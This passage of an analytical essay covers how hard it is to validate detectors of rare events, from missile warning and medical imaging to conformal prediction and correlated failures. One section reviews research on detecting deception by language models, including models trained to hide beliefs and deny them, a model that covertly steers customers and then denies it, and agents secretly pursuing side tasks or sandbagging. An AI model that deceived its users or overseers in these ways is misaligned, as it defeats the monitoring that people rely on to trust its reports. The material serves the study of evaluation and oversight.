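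Multiplying all the values of almost any input by a growing factor α eventually moves the input into a region that it never leaves. There, the gap between the highest output and the others keeps growing, which pushes the highest score towards 1. For example, if the gap between two outputs is 0.5α, the higher score is 62 per cent at α = 1, 99.3 per cent at α = 10 and 99.995 per cent at α = 20. The proof requires a mild condition that Hein and colleagues expect almost any normally trained network to meet.

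The theorem applies to inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel brightness has a maximum, so Hein and colleagues also ran experiments on ordinary images. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Its average confidence was 95 per cent on new photographs of the same kind, 80 per cent on pictures of house numbers and 83 per cent on noise. A confidence threshold that accepted 95 per cent of the new photographs also accepted 78 per cent of the house numbers. A network trained on handwritten digits did better, with an average confidence of 46 per cent on noise.

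One remedy was to train the network to give all answers equal scores on noise images altered to provoke its most confident responses. The share of house-number images accepted fell from 78 to 12 per cent, but the share hardly changed for photographs that looked much like the training images, falling from 71.5 to 71.1 per cent. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) describes a later remedy, which adds an extra answer whose score provably dominates far from the training data. Neither method is likely to help much with a new missile whose plume resembles a familiar forest fire, because that input is close to the training data.

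The theorem also does not specify which answer gets the high score. If it is "launch", the crew gets a false alarm that it can check, but if it is "no launch", nothing alerts the crew to the failure.

Engineers often measure calibration to test whether a detector's confidence is trustworthy. In a well-calibrated detector, nine in ten inputs with a score of 0.9 are events. The usual measure averages the error over all inputs, so common inputs dominate it. Suppose a detector gives all 65 launches in a year a score of 0.01 and all 77,935 other tracks a score of zero. Every launch's score is 99 percentage points too low, but the average calibration error is only 0.08 points. A detector that gave every track a score equal to the base rate would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell launches from other tracks.

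### Subgroups hidden by a good average

An overall miss rate can hide a group of events that the detector usually misses. Medical researchers call this hidden stratification when the test labels do not identify the group. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports an area under the ROC curve of 0.87 for a network that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays.

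A radiologist reviewed the collapsed lungs that the network had missed and noticed that many of these cases showed no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. In the test set, 80 per cent of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a drain. The network's area under the ROC curve was 0.94 for those patients and 0.77 for the others. It was therefore worse at finding untreated cases, which can kill, than cases that doctors had already found.

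A hip-fracture detector had a similar but smaller weakness. It found 98.1 per cent of 643 fractures, but only 91.1 per cent of the 81 in the cervical region of the bone. Those 81 were about an eighth of the fractures but accounted for about seven of the 12 misses.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare ways to find such groups. Experts can list the important subgroups in advance and label them, but this finds only the groups they think of. Reviewing errors can reveal an unexpected group, as it did with the drains. But this requires a record of the errors, and a warning centre can't review missed launches it doesn't know about.

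A program also sorted the X-rays into clusters using the network's internal numbers. On the chest X-rays, 17 per cent of the cases in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84 per cent in the low-error cluster. On X-rays of bones and joints, the clusters did not usefully separate the subgroups. The program considered only clusters with more than 100 images, and an air force with 30 recorded launches would have too few to form one.

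According to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), medical networks sometimes fail on groups of cases that do not match the information developers have about patients and images. Similarly, a missile archive might record the date, place and type of each launch but not how much thin cloud lay above it. If the detector failed on launches under thin cloud, sorting its results by missile type would not reveal this.

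### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

One safeguard is a second program that flags out-of-distribution inputs, meaning kinds of input that are absent from the training data. It might measure how far each input is from the nearest training examples and send distant ones to an analyst.

In 2022, Fang, Li and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that no algorithm that has seen only familiar inputs can learn to detect unfamiliar ones nearly as well as the best possible rule in general. The proof covers the case where the algorithm must succeed whatever the unfamiliar inputs are and however common they are.

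The reason is easiest to see when some inputs could be of either kind, such as a faint track that might be a familiar rocket or a new missile:

- If no inputs are new, the best rule is to flag nothing, which causes no errors.
- If nearly all inputs are new, the best rule is to flag everything, which causes almost none.
- If the inputs are a mixture, every rule gets some of the ambiguous ones wrong.

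The algorithm must fix its rule before it receives any new inputs. That rule's error rate changes linearly as the share of new inputs grows. To match the best rule both when no inputs are new and when all of them are, its error rate would have to be zero at every share, but no rule can achieve that on a mixture of familiar and new inputs.

Fang and colleagues also proved that the task can be impossible even when familiar and new inputs never overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) strengthened this result in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and the algorithm cannot tell whether an input in a gap is new or a familiar kind missing from the examples. But they also proved that the task becomes possible if new inputs always lie at least a fixed distance from familiar ones. Changing the threshold doesn't avoid the problem.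 In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) found similar limits for the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

These theorems rule out a safeguard that works for every new input. Particular safeguards can still work well, and both groups of researchers expect them to when the new inputs clearly differ from the training data. Subtle differences are harder to detect. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), small changes in how a hospital takes an image can make a network less accurate without triggering such a safeguard. In missile warning, an enemy has a reason to keep the differences small. A detector can also miss a familiar kind of launch, which this safeguard isn't designed to flag.

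### Abstaining when unsure

Engineers can also let the detector abstain and pass low-confidence inputs to a person. This makes a silent failure visible, but only if the detector's confidence is low for the events it would otherwise miss.

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust Deep Neural Networks?*, tested networks that look for defects in electrical parts. Their smaller test set had 105 sound parts and 16 defective ones, and the network missed one defect. When they set it to abstain below 95 per cent confidence, it flagged two sound parts and still passed the same defective part.

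The study then tested a safeguard that compares two heat maps of each image. One map marks the areas that support a particular answer, and the other marks everything the network responded to. If the network has responded to a defect but still classified the part as sound, the second map tends to look more like the map for "defect" than the map for "sound". The safeguard flagged the one defect the network had missed, along with 21 sound parts. That one success is compatible with a catch rate anywhere from 2.5 to 100 per cent.

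The larger test set, with 894 sound parts and 110 defective ones, gives a clearer comparison. The network missed 19 defects. Low confidence scores flagged two of them (exact 95 per cent interval for the share flagged, 1 to 33 per cent), and the heat maps flagged ten (29 to 76 per cent). The heat maps therefore contain information that the confidence score lacks, though they may still fail to flag most missed defects.

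Dong and colleagues caught more missed defects by changing each image slightly in the direction that made the network more likely to report a defect, so that faint defects stood out. The safeguard then flagged all 14 defects that a second network had missed. But only 250 sound parts passed without a flag, down from 881. At that rate, missile-warning crews would have to check about 45,000 of the 62,000 tracks that their detector had rejected in a year. Even with all 14 caught, the upper confidence bound on the share of misses that escape this safeguard is 19 per cent.

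### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers that is mathematically guaranteed to contain the correct one at least, say, 90 per cent of the time, a share called the coverage. It does not assume that the network's scores are true probabilities. Engineers choose a score threshold using a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples that they did not use in training. For a new input, the method returns every answer whose score passes the threshold. If both "launch" and "no launch" pass, the detector has in effect abstained.

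The standard guarantee covers all inputs together. In *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening*, Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov (2026) measured how this affects rare classes in software that screens molecules for new drugs. They aimed for 90 per cent coverage.

| Rare class | Share of molecules | Coverage with one threshold | Coverage with a threshold per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not enter the brain | 23% | 64.8% | 90.3% |
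| Positive in a toxicity test | 16% | 38.9% | 89.4% |
| Failed clinical trials for toxicity | 8% | 4.2% | 94.6% |

In the first data set, coverage over all molecules was 90.2 per cent, which met the target, and ordinary calibration was also acceptable. But coverage was 25 points below the target for the rare class and about 8 points above it for the common class. The common class was 3.3 times as large, so its excess could offset a shortfall of about 26 points in the rare class.

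On the missile tracks, overall coverage would be as uninformative as accuracy, because a method could reach 99.9 per cent coverage without covering any launches.

Separate thresholds fix this, but they need examples of the rare class. As with conformal risk control, limiting the average miss rate to 1 per cent takes at least 99 launches. The next launch from the same source is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 scores. If engineers set the threshold at the lowest of the first 99, the detector misses the new launch only if it ranks last, which has a 1 per cent chance. With fewer launches, the standard procedure includes every possible answer in the set, as *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) explains. For a missile detector, that would mean treating every track as a possible launch.

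Separate thresholds can also leave the user with few clear answers. For clinical-trial toxicity, the method returned 1.75 answers per molecule on average, so it gave both "toxic" and "not toxic" for at least three quarters of the molecules.

The 99 per cent is an average over all the calibration sets engineers might have drawn. With any one set of 99 launches, there is a 37 per cent chance that the true miss rate is above 1 per cent, and a 5 per cent chance that it is above 3 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate is below 1 per cent, engineers need 299 launches, the same number they would need in a test where the detector missed none. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests that 1,000 calibration examples are enough for most purposes. At 65 real missile events a year, collecting that many would take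 more than 15 years.

*Predicted Class Correction* (2026) estimates thresholds for classes with no calibration examples from the network's parameters, using the pattern found in classes that do have examples. Its guarantee applies only to the average over all inputs, so the threshold for a missile that nobody has recorded would be an informed guess.

### What happens to a guarantee when conditions change

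These guarantees, like the bound for a test without misses, no longer hold if an enemy fires a missile fainter than those in the calibration set, and engineers cannot detect the failure from the calculation.

*False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) measured how often such guarantees fail for detectors that identify faulty machines by sound or look for AI-generated images. Each detector clears an input if the input's risk score is low enough and otherwise abstains. The user sets a budget, which is the largest acceptable share of faults or fakes among the cleared inputs.

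Many engineers choose the loosest threshold that stays within the error budget on their calibration examples. With 200 simulated examples and a budget of 5 per cent, this rule went over budget on new data in 49 to 73 per cent of trials, because it tends to pick a threshold at which the calibration sample happened to contain few errors. A stricter rule, which uses the exact upper confidence bound on the error rate instead of the observed rate, never went over budget in these trials, but it cleared fewer than 1 per cent of inputs.

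Zhou and Wang then simulated six groups of inputs that differed in how common faults were and how easy the faults were to detect. In one version of the test, every group appeared in both the calibration and the test data. In the other, they calibrated on three groups and tested on the remaining three. The table shows how often the stricter rule exceeded the budget. Its guarantee allows this in up to 10 per cent of trials.

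| Budget | Same groups | New groups | New groups, strictest threshold of any calibration group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 27% | 1% |
| 20% | 1% | 30% | 7% |

Using the strictest threshold brought the failures back within the allowed rate. But when that rate was 10 per cent, the detector cleared only 2 per cent of inputs, down from 62 per cent, so people would have had to check nearly everything.

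Whether the rule failed depended on which groups were new. In the tests on AI-generated images, Zhou and Wang calibrated on four generators and tested on three others. The rule never exceeded its 20 per cent limit when the test included at most one of the three hardest generators. It exceeded the limit in 21 per cent of runs with two of them and in every run with all three. An operator can't know in advance whether a new weapon will be one of the hard cases.

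A budget of this kind is also unsuitable for a very rare event. Launches make up only 0.08 per cent of the missile tracks, so a detector that cleared every track would miss every launch and still easily meet a budget of 1 per cent.

### Who checks the safeguard?

A safeguard that flags a detector's misses is itself a detector of rare events, so it needs validation too. If the first detector looks for launches, the safeguard has to find the launches that the detector missed, which are even rarer.

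Suppose a missile detector misses 5 per cent of launches, and engineers want to show that a safeguard fails to flag at most 10 per cent of those misses, so that the whole system misses at most 0.5 per cent of launches. To show this, the safeguard would have to flag 29 misses out of 29, and the detector would produce that many in about 580 launches. Testing the detector and safeguard together as one system would take 598 launches without a miss to show the same 0.5 per cent. Either test would take about nine years, so the safeguard may improve the system but doesn't make it quicker to validate.

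Engineers could get more misses by weakening the detector, for example by training it on fewer launches. But a weakened detector would probably miss many launches that are only slightly faint, and catching those is limited evidence that the safeguard would catch the stranger launches a good detector misses. A third program to check the safeguard would have even fewer positive examples.

Some silent failures, though, have simple causes that people can find without waiting for a real event. If Omnilert's account is right, somebody carrying a replica gun around the cafeteria at Antioch High School would have discovered that the software could not detect a gun in part of the room. A missile-warning crew can feed a recorded launch into the live system every day and check that an alarm follows. This test would reveal a broken connection or a badly set threshold, but not whether the detector would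 recognise a missile that no one has recorded.

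## Events whose true label is uncertain, including deception by AI models

A recorded launch makes a good daily test because we know its true label. Most test inputs are labeled by people or programs that sometimes make mistakes, and when events are rare, a few wrong labels can make the test results unreliable.

### How a few wrong labels distort a test

Suppose a million inputs contain 100 real events, and labellers wrongly mark 0.1 per cent of the negatives as events. That adds about 1,000 false events. A perfect detector would report only the real ones, so its measured recall, the share of labelled events it catches, would be 100 of 1,100, or about 9 per cent. If half of the inputs were real events, the same error rate would lower measured recall only to 99.9 per cent.

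The 9 per cent is the precision of the labels, calculated by applying the formula for a detector's precision to the labellers. In a year of missile tracks, with 65 launches among 78,000 tracks, a labelling error rate of 0.1 per cent adds 78 false launches, so a perfect detector appears to catch 45 per cent of the tracks labelled as launches.

Labellers can also overlook real events. If they miss ten of the 100, a perfect detector seems to raise ten false alarms, which hardly changes its false alarm rate. But a detector that misses the same ten events looks perfect, and one trained on the same labellers' work can easily miss them.

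Re-checking the 1,100 marked events takes much less work than re-checking a million inputs and removes most of the false ones, but it can't find events that the labellers overlooked. If reviewers re-check only the inputs on which the detector and the labels disagree, the detector's score can only rise, because they never look at inputs that both got wrong.

Scientists at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US Department of Energy lab, look for the decay of argon-37, a gas that can reveal a past nuclear test. The decay produces pulses in their instruments, but so do light switches and phone calls. According to PNNL's *Enhanced Detection of Nuclear Events, Thanks to Deep Learning* (2018), experts judge each pulse by features such as its energy and shape, and find some pulses hard to interpret. Nobody can go back and inspect the atom, so an expert's reading has to serve as the true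 label.

The scientists trained a deep network on 32,000 pulses. In a test on 10,000, it classified 99.9 per cent correctly, against 96.1 per cent for the best conventional program. On the 400 hardest pulses, the network was right about 386 and the conventional program about 14. These counts add up to 400, as they would if the 400 were simply the pulses on which the programs disagreed. Nearly all of both programs' errors were among these pulses, where an expert's reading is also least reliable. The expert could have mislabelled the 14 pulses counted as the network's errors, and some of its 386 successes could be expert mistakes that it learned to reproduce. PNNL describes the network as sometimes better than experts, but measuring its agreement with an expert can't show that. To test the claim, the scientists would need pulses of known origin, for example from argon-37 that they had added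 themselves.

### Why deception is hard to label

Every pulse has a definite cause, even if nobody can establish it, but researchers may not agree on what counts as deception by a language model. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody can yet test a deception detector properly, because researchers have too few examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

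Strategic deception is a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to achieve something. To label a model's false statement as strategic deception, the labeller has to know that the model believes something different and what it is trying to achieve. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will conclude. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum. To tell whether a model is deceiving strategically, researchers have to change the circumstances and see whether its behaviour changes as it would if the model were following a plan.

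Observers are unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its aims, so different combinations of the two can explain the same answer. With an animal, they can guess the aim, such as food or escape, and then infer its beliefs from its actions. In ordinary conversation, a model only produces text, so there are no other actions that could contradict its words.

Models rarely deceive spontaneously in tests, so researchers usually instruct them to lie or invent a situation that encourages it. Lies produced this way may differ from spontaneous ones. In one such test, the model plays a secret service agent who has a reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that all was well, but it also described the agent's posture and facial expression, as if writing a story, so it may have been playing a character rather than trying to deceive anyone. When Smith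 and colleagues asked the model who would write prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, a different model, it was hard to persuade otherwise. Its claim to be Qwen was false but may have been sincere.

Researchers have tried several ways around the problem. They can ignore intent and look for any statement that the model believes to be false, but they still have to know what it believes. They can take labels from the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before answering. This works fairly well with current models, but it mislabels deception as honest when the model doesn't spell it out. They can also train a belief into a model, but then they have to check that the training produced a belief rather than an automatic response.

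Smith and colleagues allow that a detector trained on simple lies may also recognise strategic ones, but nobody can yet demonstrate that it does. This matters much more for a safety case that relies on a detector to show that a model has no hidden goal than for a company that investigates every alarm anyway. The company can use a detector that responds to misbehaviour in general, whether or not the misbehaviour involves deception.

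### A test with verified beliefs

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried to meet this objection by training 13 models to hide a belief and checking that they held it. For example, they trained one model to believe that the user is a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When the user asked for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, the model used feminine endings and gave the reason in its chain of thought. When the user asked directly, the model wrote in its chain of thought that it knew the user's gender, but answered that it didn't.

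For comparison, the researchers instructed 31 other models to lie about trivia. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, which made about 5,000 test samples, and ran four detectors:

- A judge, which is another language model, reads the chain of thought.
- A classifier asks follow-up questions and uses the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no".
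- Two probes read the model's activations, the numbers inside its network as it works. One of them learned from cases in which somebody had asked the model whether it lied.

The study measures balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged. Guessing scores 0.5. On lies the models were instructed to tell, the classifier and the probes had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85. On lies the models were trained to tell, two of them fell to 0.50 and 0.52, and the new probe fell to 0.65. A detector could score 0.65 by catching 40 per cent of lies and flagging 10 per cent of honest answers. If one answer in 10,000 were a lie, only about one in 2,500 of that detector's alarms would be real.

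The judge scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but the test was biased in its favour because the researchers had used the chain of thought to verify model beliefs. They conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

In a well-known experiment with probes, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a recall of at least 96 per cent at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. Cooney and colleagues repeated the experiment and found a discrepancy in the program that set the threshold. With the threshold corrected, recall was 73.2 per cent.

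### Other results from 2026

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, measured how unstable labels for lies can be. They collected about 200,000 examples in 12 kinds of situation and looked for answers that contradicted what the same model had said in a neutral setting. Another model, GPT-5, then re-checked the labels with full information and changed about 25 per cent of them. In the category that tests whether a model judges a message differently when told that it wrote the message, 46 per cent of the labels were unstable. In the sycophancy tests, many of the supposed lies were probably random variation in the answers.

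Detectors trained on half of the lie types had an area under the ROC curve of 0.95 on those types and between 0.70 and 0.75 on the rest. Wrong labels may explain part of this gap, but the detectors also seem to have learned the surface features of each situation. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, by Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, reports a clear case of such a shortcut in a detector for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. The detector had learned to tell models apart, so its recall was 89 per cent when honest and deceptive texts came from different models but 2 per cent when they came from the same one. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* describes a contest in which each of five simple probes gave reversed results on at least one unfamiliar data set.

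The most encouraging results come from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026), which describes probes trained on 163,016 conversations. Half of these contain a statement that the model should know to be false from the conversation itself. The paper estimates that 0.74 per cent of its labels are wrong, taking the judgment of Claude Fable 5 as correct. That error rate hardly matters when half the conversations contain lies. But in a million answers with 100 lies, it would mislabel about 7,400 honest answers as lies, and a perfect detector would appear to catch only 1.3 per cent of the lies.

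The researchers tested the probes on AI agents that carried out a task for a user while secretly pursuing another. The best probe had an ROC area of 0.987. On the largest Qwen model, at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent per step, one probe flagged at least 25 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a separate language model that read the agent's actions. The researchers set each threshold on the same steps they used for scoring, which may inflate the results. A false alarm rate of 1 per cent per step is also high for long tasks. If errors were independent, an honest agent would have a 39 per cent chance of triggering at least one false alarm in a 50-step task. The agents were also following instructions to pursue the secret task, so the test can't measure how well the probes would detect spontaneous sabotage.

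*AgentDecept* (2026) shows how much a detection rate can depend on the threshold. Its probe for falsified reports had an area under the ROC curve of 0.979, but it detected only 56.8 per cent of the deceptive runs at a false alarm rate of 2 per cent, and 18.9 per cent at 1 per cent.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested probes on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney's study. The ROC area was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight. These results look much better than Cooney's, but part of the difference may be because ROC area, unlike balanced accuracy, doesn't depend on a threshold. A simpler method, which compares the model's probabilities of admitting and denying a lie, did about as well as the probe, with a median area of 0.913 against 0.908.

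The eighth model steers business customers towards a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, and denies doing so. The probe recognised 94 per cent of these false denials at a false alarm rate of 2 per cent. The model makes the same denial to customers on the free tier, whom it doesn't steer, but the probe flagged only 2 per cent of those denials at the same false alarm rate, which is no better than chance. The researchers suggest that the model does not believe it has the goal when it serves free customers. If so, the probe was right to leave nearly all of these denials unflagged, but otherwise it missed 98 per cent of the lies. Deciding which is true requires independent evidence of what the model believes, because using the probe as that evidence would mean testing it against its own output.

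### Estimating a probability too small to observe

An AI company may also want to know how often a model will do something it has never done in testing. Rare-event simulation, described earlier, can help if engineers know how to make the behaviour more common. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared this approach with one that doesn't require finding any examples of the behaviour.

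The researchers used three small language models and random inputs, such as strings of English words or computer code. The rare event was the model choosing one particular token (a word or part of a word) as its next output. The researchers ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs to measure the true probabilities, then selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method estimated these probabilities using roughly 65,000 runs, too few for most of the tokens to appear even once.

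Two methods used importance sampling, which is only as good as its search for inputs that make the token more likely.

The alternative, activation extrapolation, records the model's activations on ordinary inputs and estimates how often they would produce the token. The better version splits each set of activations into two parts, *a* and *b*, and combines every *a* with every *b*. This makes 4.3 billion combinations from 65,000 real inputs, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the token. If both parts contribute equally to the event, estimating a probability of one in 100 million takes only about 10,000 inputs instead of 100 million. This version assumes that *a* and *b* vary independently. A simpler version assumes that the gap between the token's score and the leading token's score follows a bell curve.

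The table shows the average loss, *p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1, where *p* is the true probability and *q* the estimate. A perfect estimate has a loss of zero.

| Method | 1-layer model | 2-layer model | 4-layer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Extrapolation with a bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Extrapolation by recombining parts | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
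| Importance sampling, each input token separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, whole inputs | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, but its loss of 1.48 is still large. A method that underestimated every probability by a factor of nearly 4, or overestimated every one by a factor of about 11, would have the same loss. Recombining parts became less accurate as the models grew, and even a four-layer model is tiny by current standards. Wu and Hilton still consider extrapolation promising because searching for an input that produces the rare output can be hopeless. For example, nobody can find an input that makes a cryptographic hash function produce a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to calculate by treating the outputs as random.

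The losses also make all the methods look better than they are. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Without this adjustment, the importance-sampling estimates for the rarest tokens were often exactly zero, because the search found no example. Recombining parts gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens. For a safety test, overestimating is the better error, because a company could take an estimate of zero to mean that a behaviour never happens.

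Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to whole answers, altering a model's activations to make harmful answers common. Their weighted estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Harmful answers are often rare rather than absent. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took its single most likely answer, but to 74 per cent of them at least once when they sampled 10,000 answers per request. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that an estimate can become very unstable or collapse if the altered model rarely produces some of the failures.

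### Forecasting from the largest observed risks

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely the worst query is to produce an unwanted behaviour when a model receives far more queries than its developers tested. They first estimate this probability for each test query, even if no sampled answer has shown the behaviour. They then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities to the larger number of queries.

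Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. The forecast assumes that for large *n*

−ln *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

where *C* and *k* are constants estimated from those ten queries. Suppose *Q* is one in a million at *n* = 100 and one in 10,000 at *n* = 1,000. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, a factor of two thirds, and the formula applies the same factor at each further step. That gives about 1 in 460 at *n* = 10,000 and 1 in 60 at *n* = 100,000.

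Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives some reason to expect this pattern, but it doesn't guarantee that ten queries out of a few hundred are far enough into the tail. The forecast also assumes that future queries come from the same source as the test queries.

The researchers tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. They were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries.

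The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the 72 per cent, the remaining 28 per cent must have been wrong by an average factor of at least 3,000. The method did much better on multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Its average error was a factor of about 1.5 on questions where no test prompt had made the model prefer the misaligned answer. But the answer a model chooses from a list may not predict what it does when it acts freely.

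Jones and colleagues never forecast for more than a thousand times as many queries as they started with, whereas a popular model receives billions. They also didn't test their forecasts on a different kind of query, and small changes can matter a great deal. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. For one request to Phi-4, the worst of 25 rewordings raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19 per cent. They also successfully forecast the worst case among unseen queries, but those queries came from a random split of a single collection and were only 2.3 times as numerous as the ones used to make the forecast.

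A model that behaves well only when it appears to be under test would break the assumption that test queries resemble real ones. Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution of inputs broad enough to give every input the model could receive some probability, however small. Their experiments used short random strings, a much narrower distribution.

All these methods also need a rule or a judge to decide whether an output shows the behaviour. Deception is harder to recognise than a single token. Suppose a model deceives its users in one answer in a million, and a judge wrongly flags one honest answer in 10,000. Even with unlimited sampling, the estimated frequency would be about 100 times too high. Reviewers could correct the estimate by checking the flagged answers, but only if they could tell which were deceptive.

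## Second sensors, human operators and the decision to rely on a detector

People who defend a detector with an unknown miss rate often point out that another sensor covers the same sky and that an officer looks at every alarm. Whether these safeguards make up for the missing evidence depends on how often they fail on the same events as the detector.

### When two detectors miss the same event

Suppose two detectors each miss a share *p* of events, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. The share that both miss is

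*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

If two detectors each miss 10 per cent of events and their errors are independent, both miss the same event 1 per cent of the time. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, that rises to 5.5 per cent, so the second detector roughly halves the miss rate instead of cutting it to a tenth.

The same formula applies to false alarms, where even a slight correlation matters because *p* is small. If two detectors each raise a false alarm on one input in 1,000, and their false alarms are independent, both will do so on one input in a million. A correlation of 0.01 raises that to 11 in a million.

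The benefit also depends on how operators combine the two. The table assumes that each detector misses 10 per cent of events.

| Rule | Events missed, independent errors | Events missed, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm if either detector reports an event | 1% | 5.5% |
| Alarm only if both report it | 19% | 14.5% |

The operators who warn of an attack on North America want confirmation from both infrared and radar. This is closer to the lower row, which gives fewer false alarms but more misses. With three detectors, a two-out-of-three vote reduces both kinds of error, and it misses 2.8 per cent of events if the errors are independent.

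### Twenty-seven programs for one radar problem

Engineers have long hoped that if several teams write the same program separately, the versions will make independent errors and can be combined by a vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of this on a small problem from missile defence. Twenty-seven students at universities in Virginia and California each wrote a program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all the programs on a million more tests and compared their answers with those of a reference program.

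Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07 per cent. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, whereas independent errors would have produced about 126. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs of programs would have been almost useless as backups for each other, and nobody could have identified them without running the tests. One Californian program failed on 97 tests, and a particular Virginian program failed on 94 of the same tests. Another Californian program failed on 260 tests, but none of the nine Virginian programs failed on any of those.

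The students had instructions not to discuss the project, yet several made the same mistakes. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places. They add that their result comes from one small problem and that voting may still help, though perhaps less than the theory predicts.

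People are experimenting with N-version programming again now that language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). If one model writes all the versions, they may well share more mistakes than the students' programs did. Deep networks trained on the same launches may likewise learn the same shortcut.

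### Why tests cannot establish independence

With enough launches, testers could check whether two detectors' errors are correlated. If each detector misses 10 per cent of launches and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that they never miss the same launch is 0.35 per cent over 100 launches but 18 per cent over 30. Finding no shared misses in 30 launches would therefore be weak evidence that the errors are uncorrelated.

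Butler and Finelli (1991) explain in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that the problem is far worse for very reliable systems. Suppose that two versions of a program each fail about once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, the assumption of independence underestimates the rate of joint failure by a factor of 1,000. But testers who ran the system for 100 years would have a 92 per cent chance of seeing no joint failure.

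Tests can therefore show that systems do not fail independently, as they did for the students' programs, but they cannot establish independence at such low failure rates. Testers have to measure the joint failure rate directly, which takes as many trials as testing a single system to the same standard. Showing that two missile detectors together miss at most 1 per cent of launches takes the same 299 launches as showing it for one.

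Butler and Finelli accept independence as a reasonable assumption for hardware that wears out, provided that the parts have separate housings and power supplies. Satellites and radars have some of this independence because they rely on different physics. Sunlight reflected from a cloud can trigger an infrared sensor but produces no radar echo, and the rising moon can trigger a radar but has no exhaust plume for a satellite to detect. This is a good reason to expect few shared false alarms from the sensors themselves.

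Comparing satellite and radar data is a much weaker check on any system that handles data from both. In June 1980 the satellites and radars showed no attack, but a faulty chip in the communications between command centres produced a false warning. If a contractor trains one network on satellite data and another on radar data, but uses the same simulated attack for both, both networks can learn the simulation's errors. Misses may also be more correlated than false alarms, because an enemy planning an attack has good reason to disable both kinds of sensor at once.

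Waiting for a second sensor also takes time, since a radar can't confirm a launch until the missile has risen into its view. Software that merges the raw data from both sensors could avoid some of the delay and might find faint patterns that neither sensor reveals alone. But the crew would then receive a single conclusion and couldn't compare separate ones from each sensor.

### People who search for rare things

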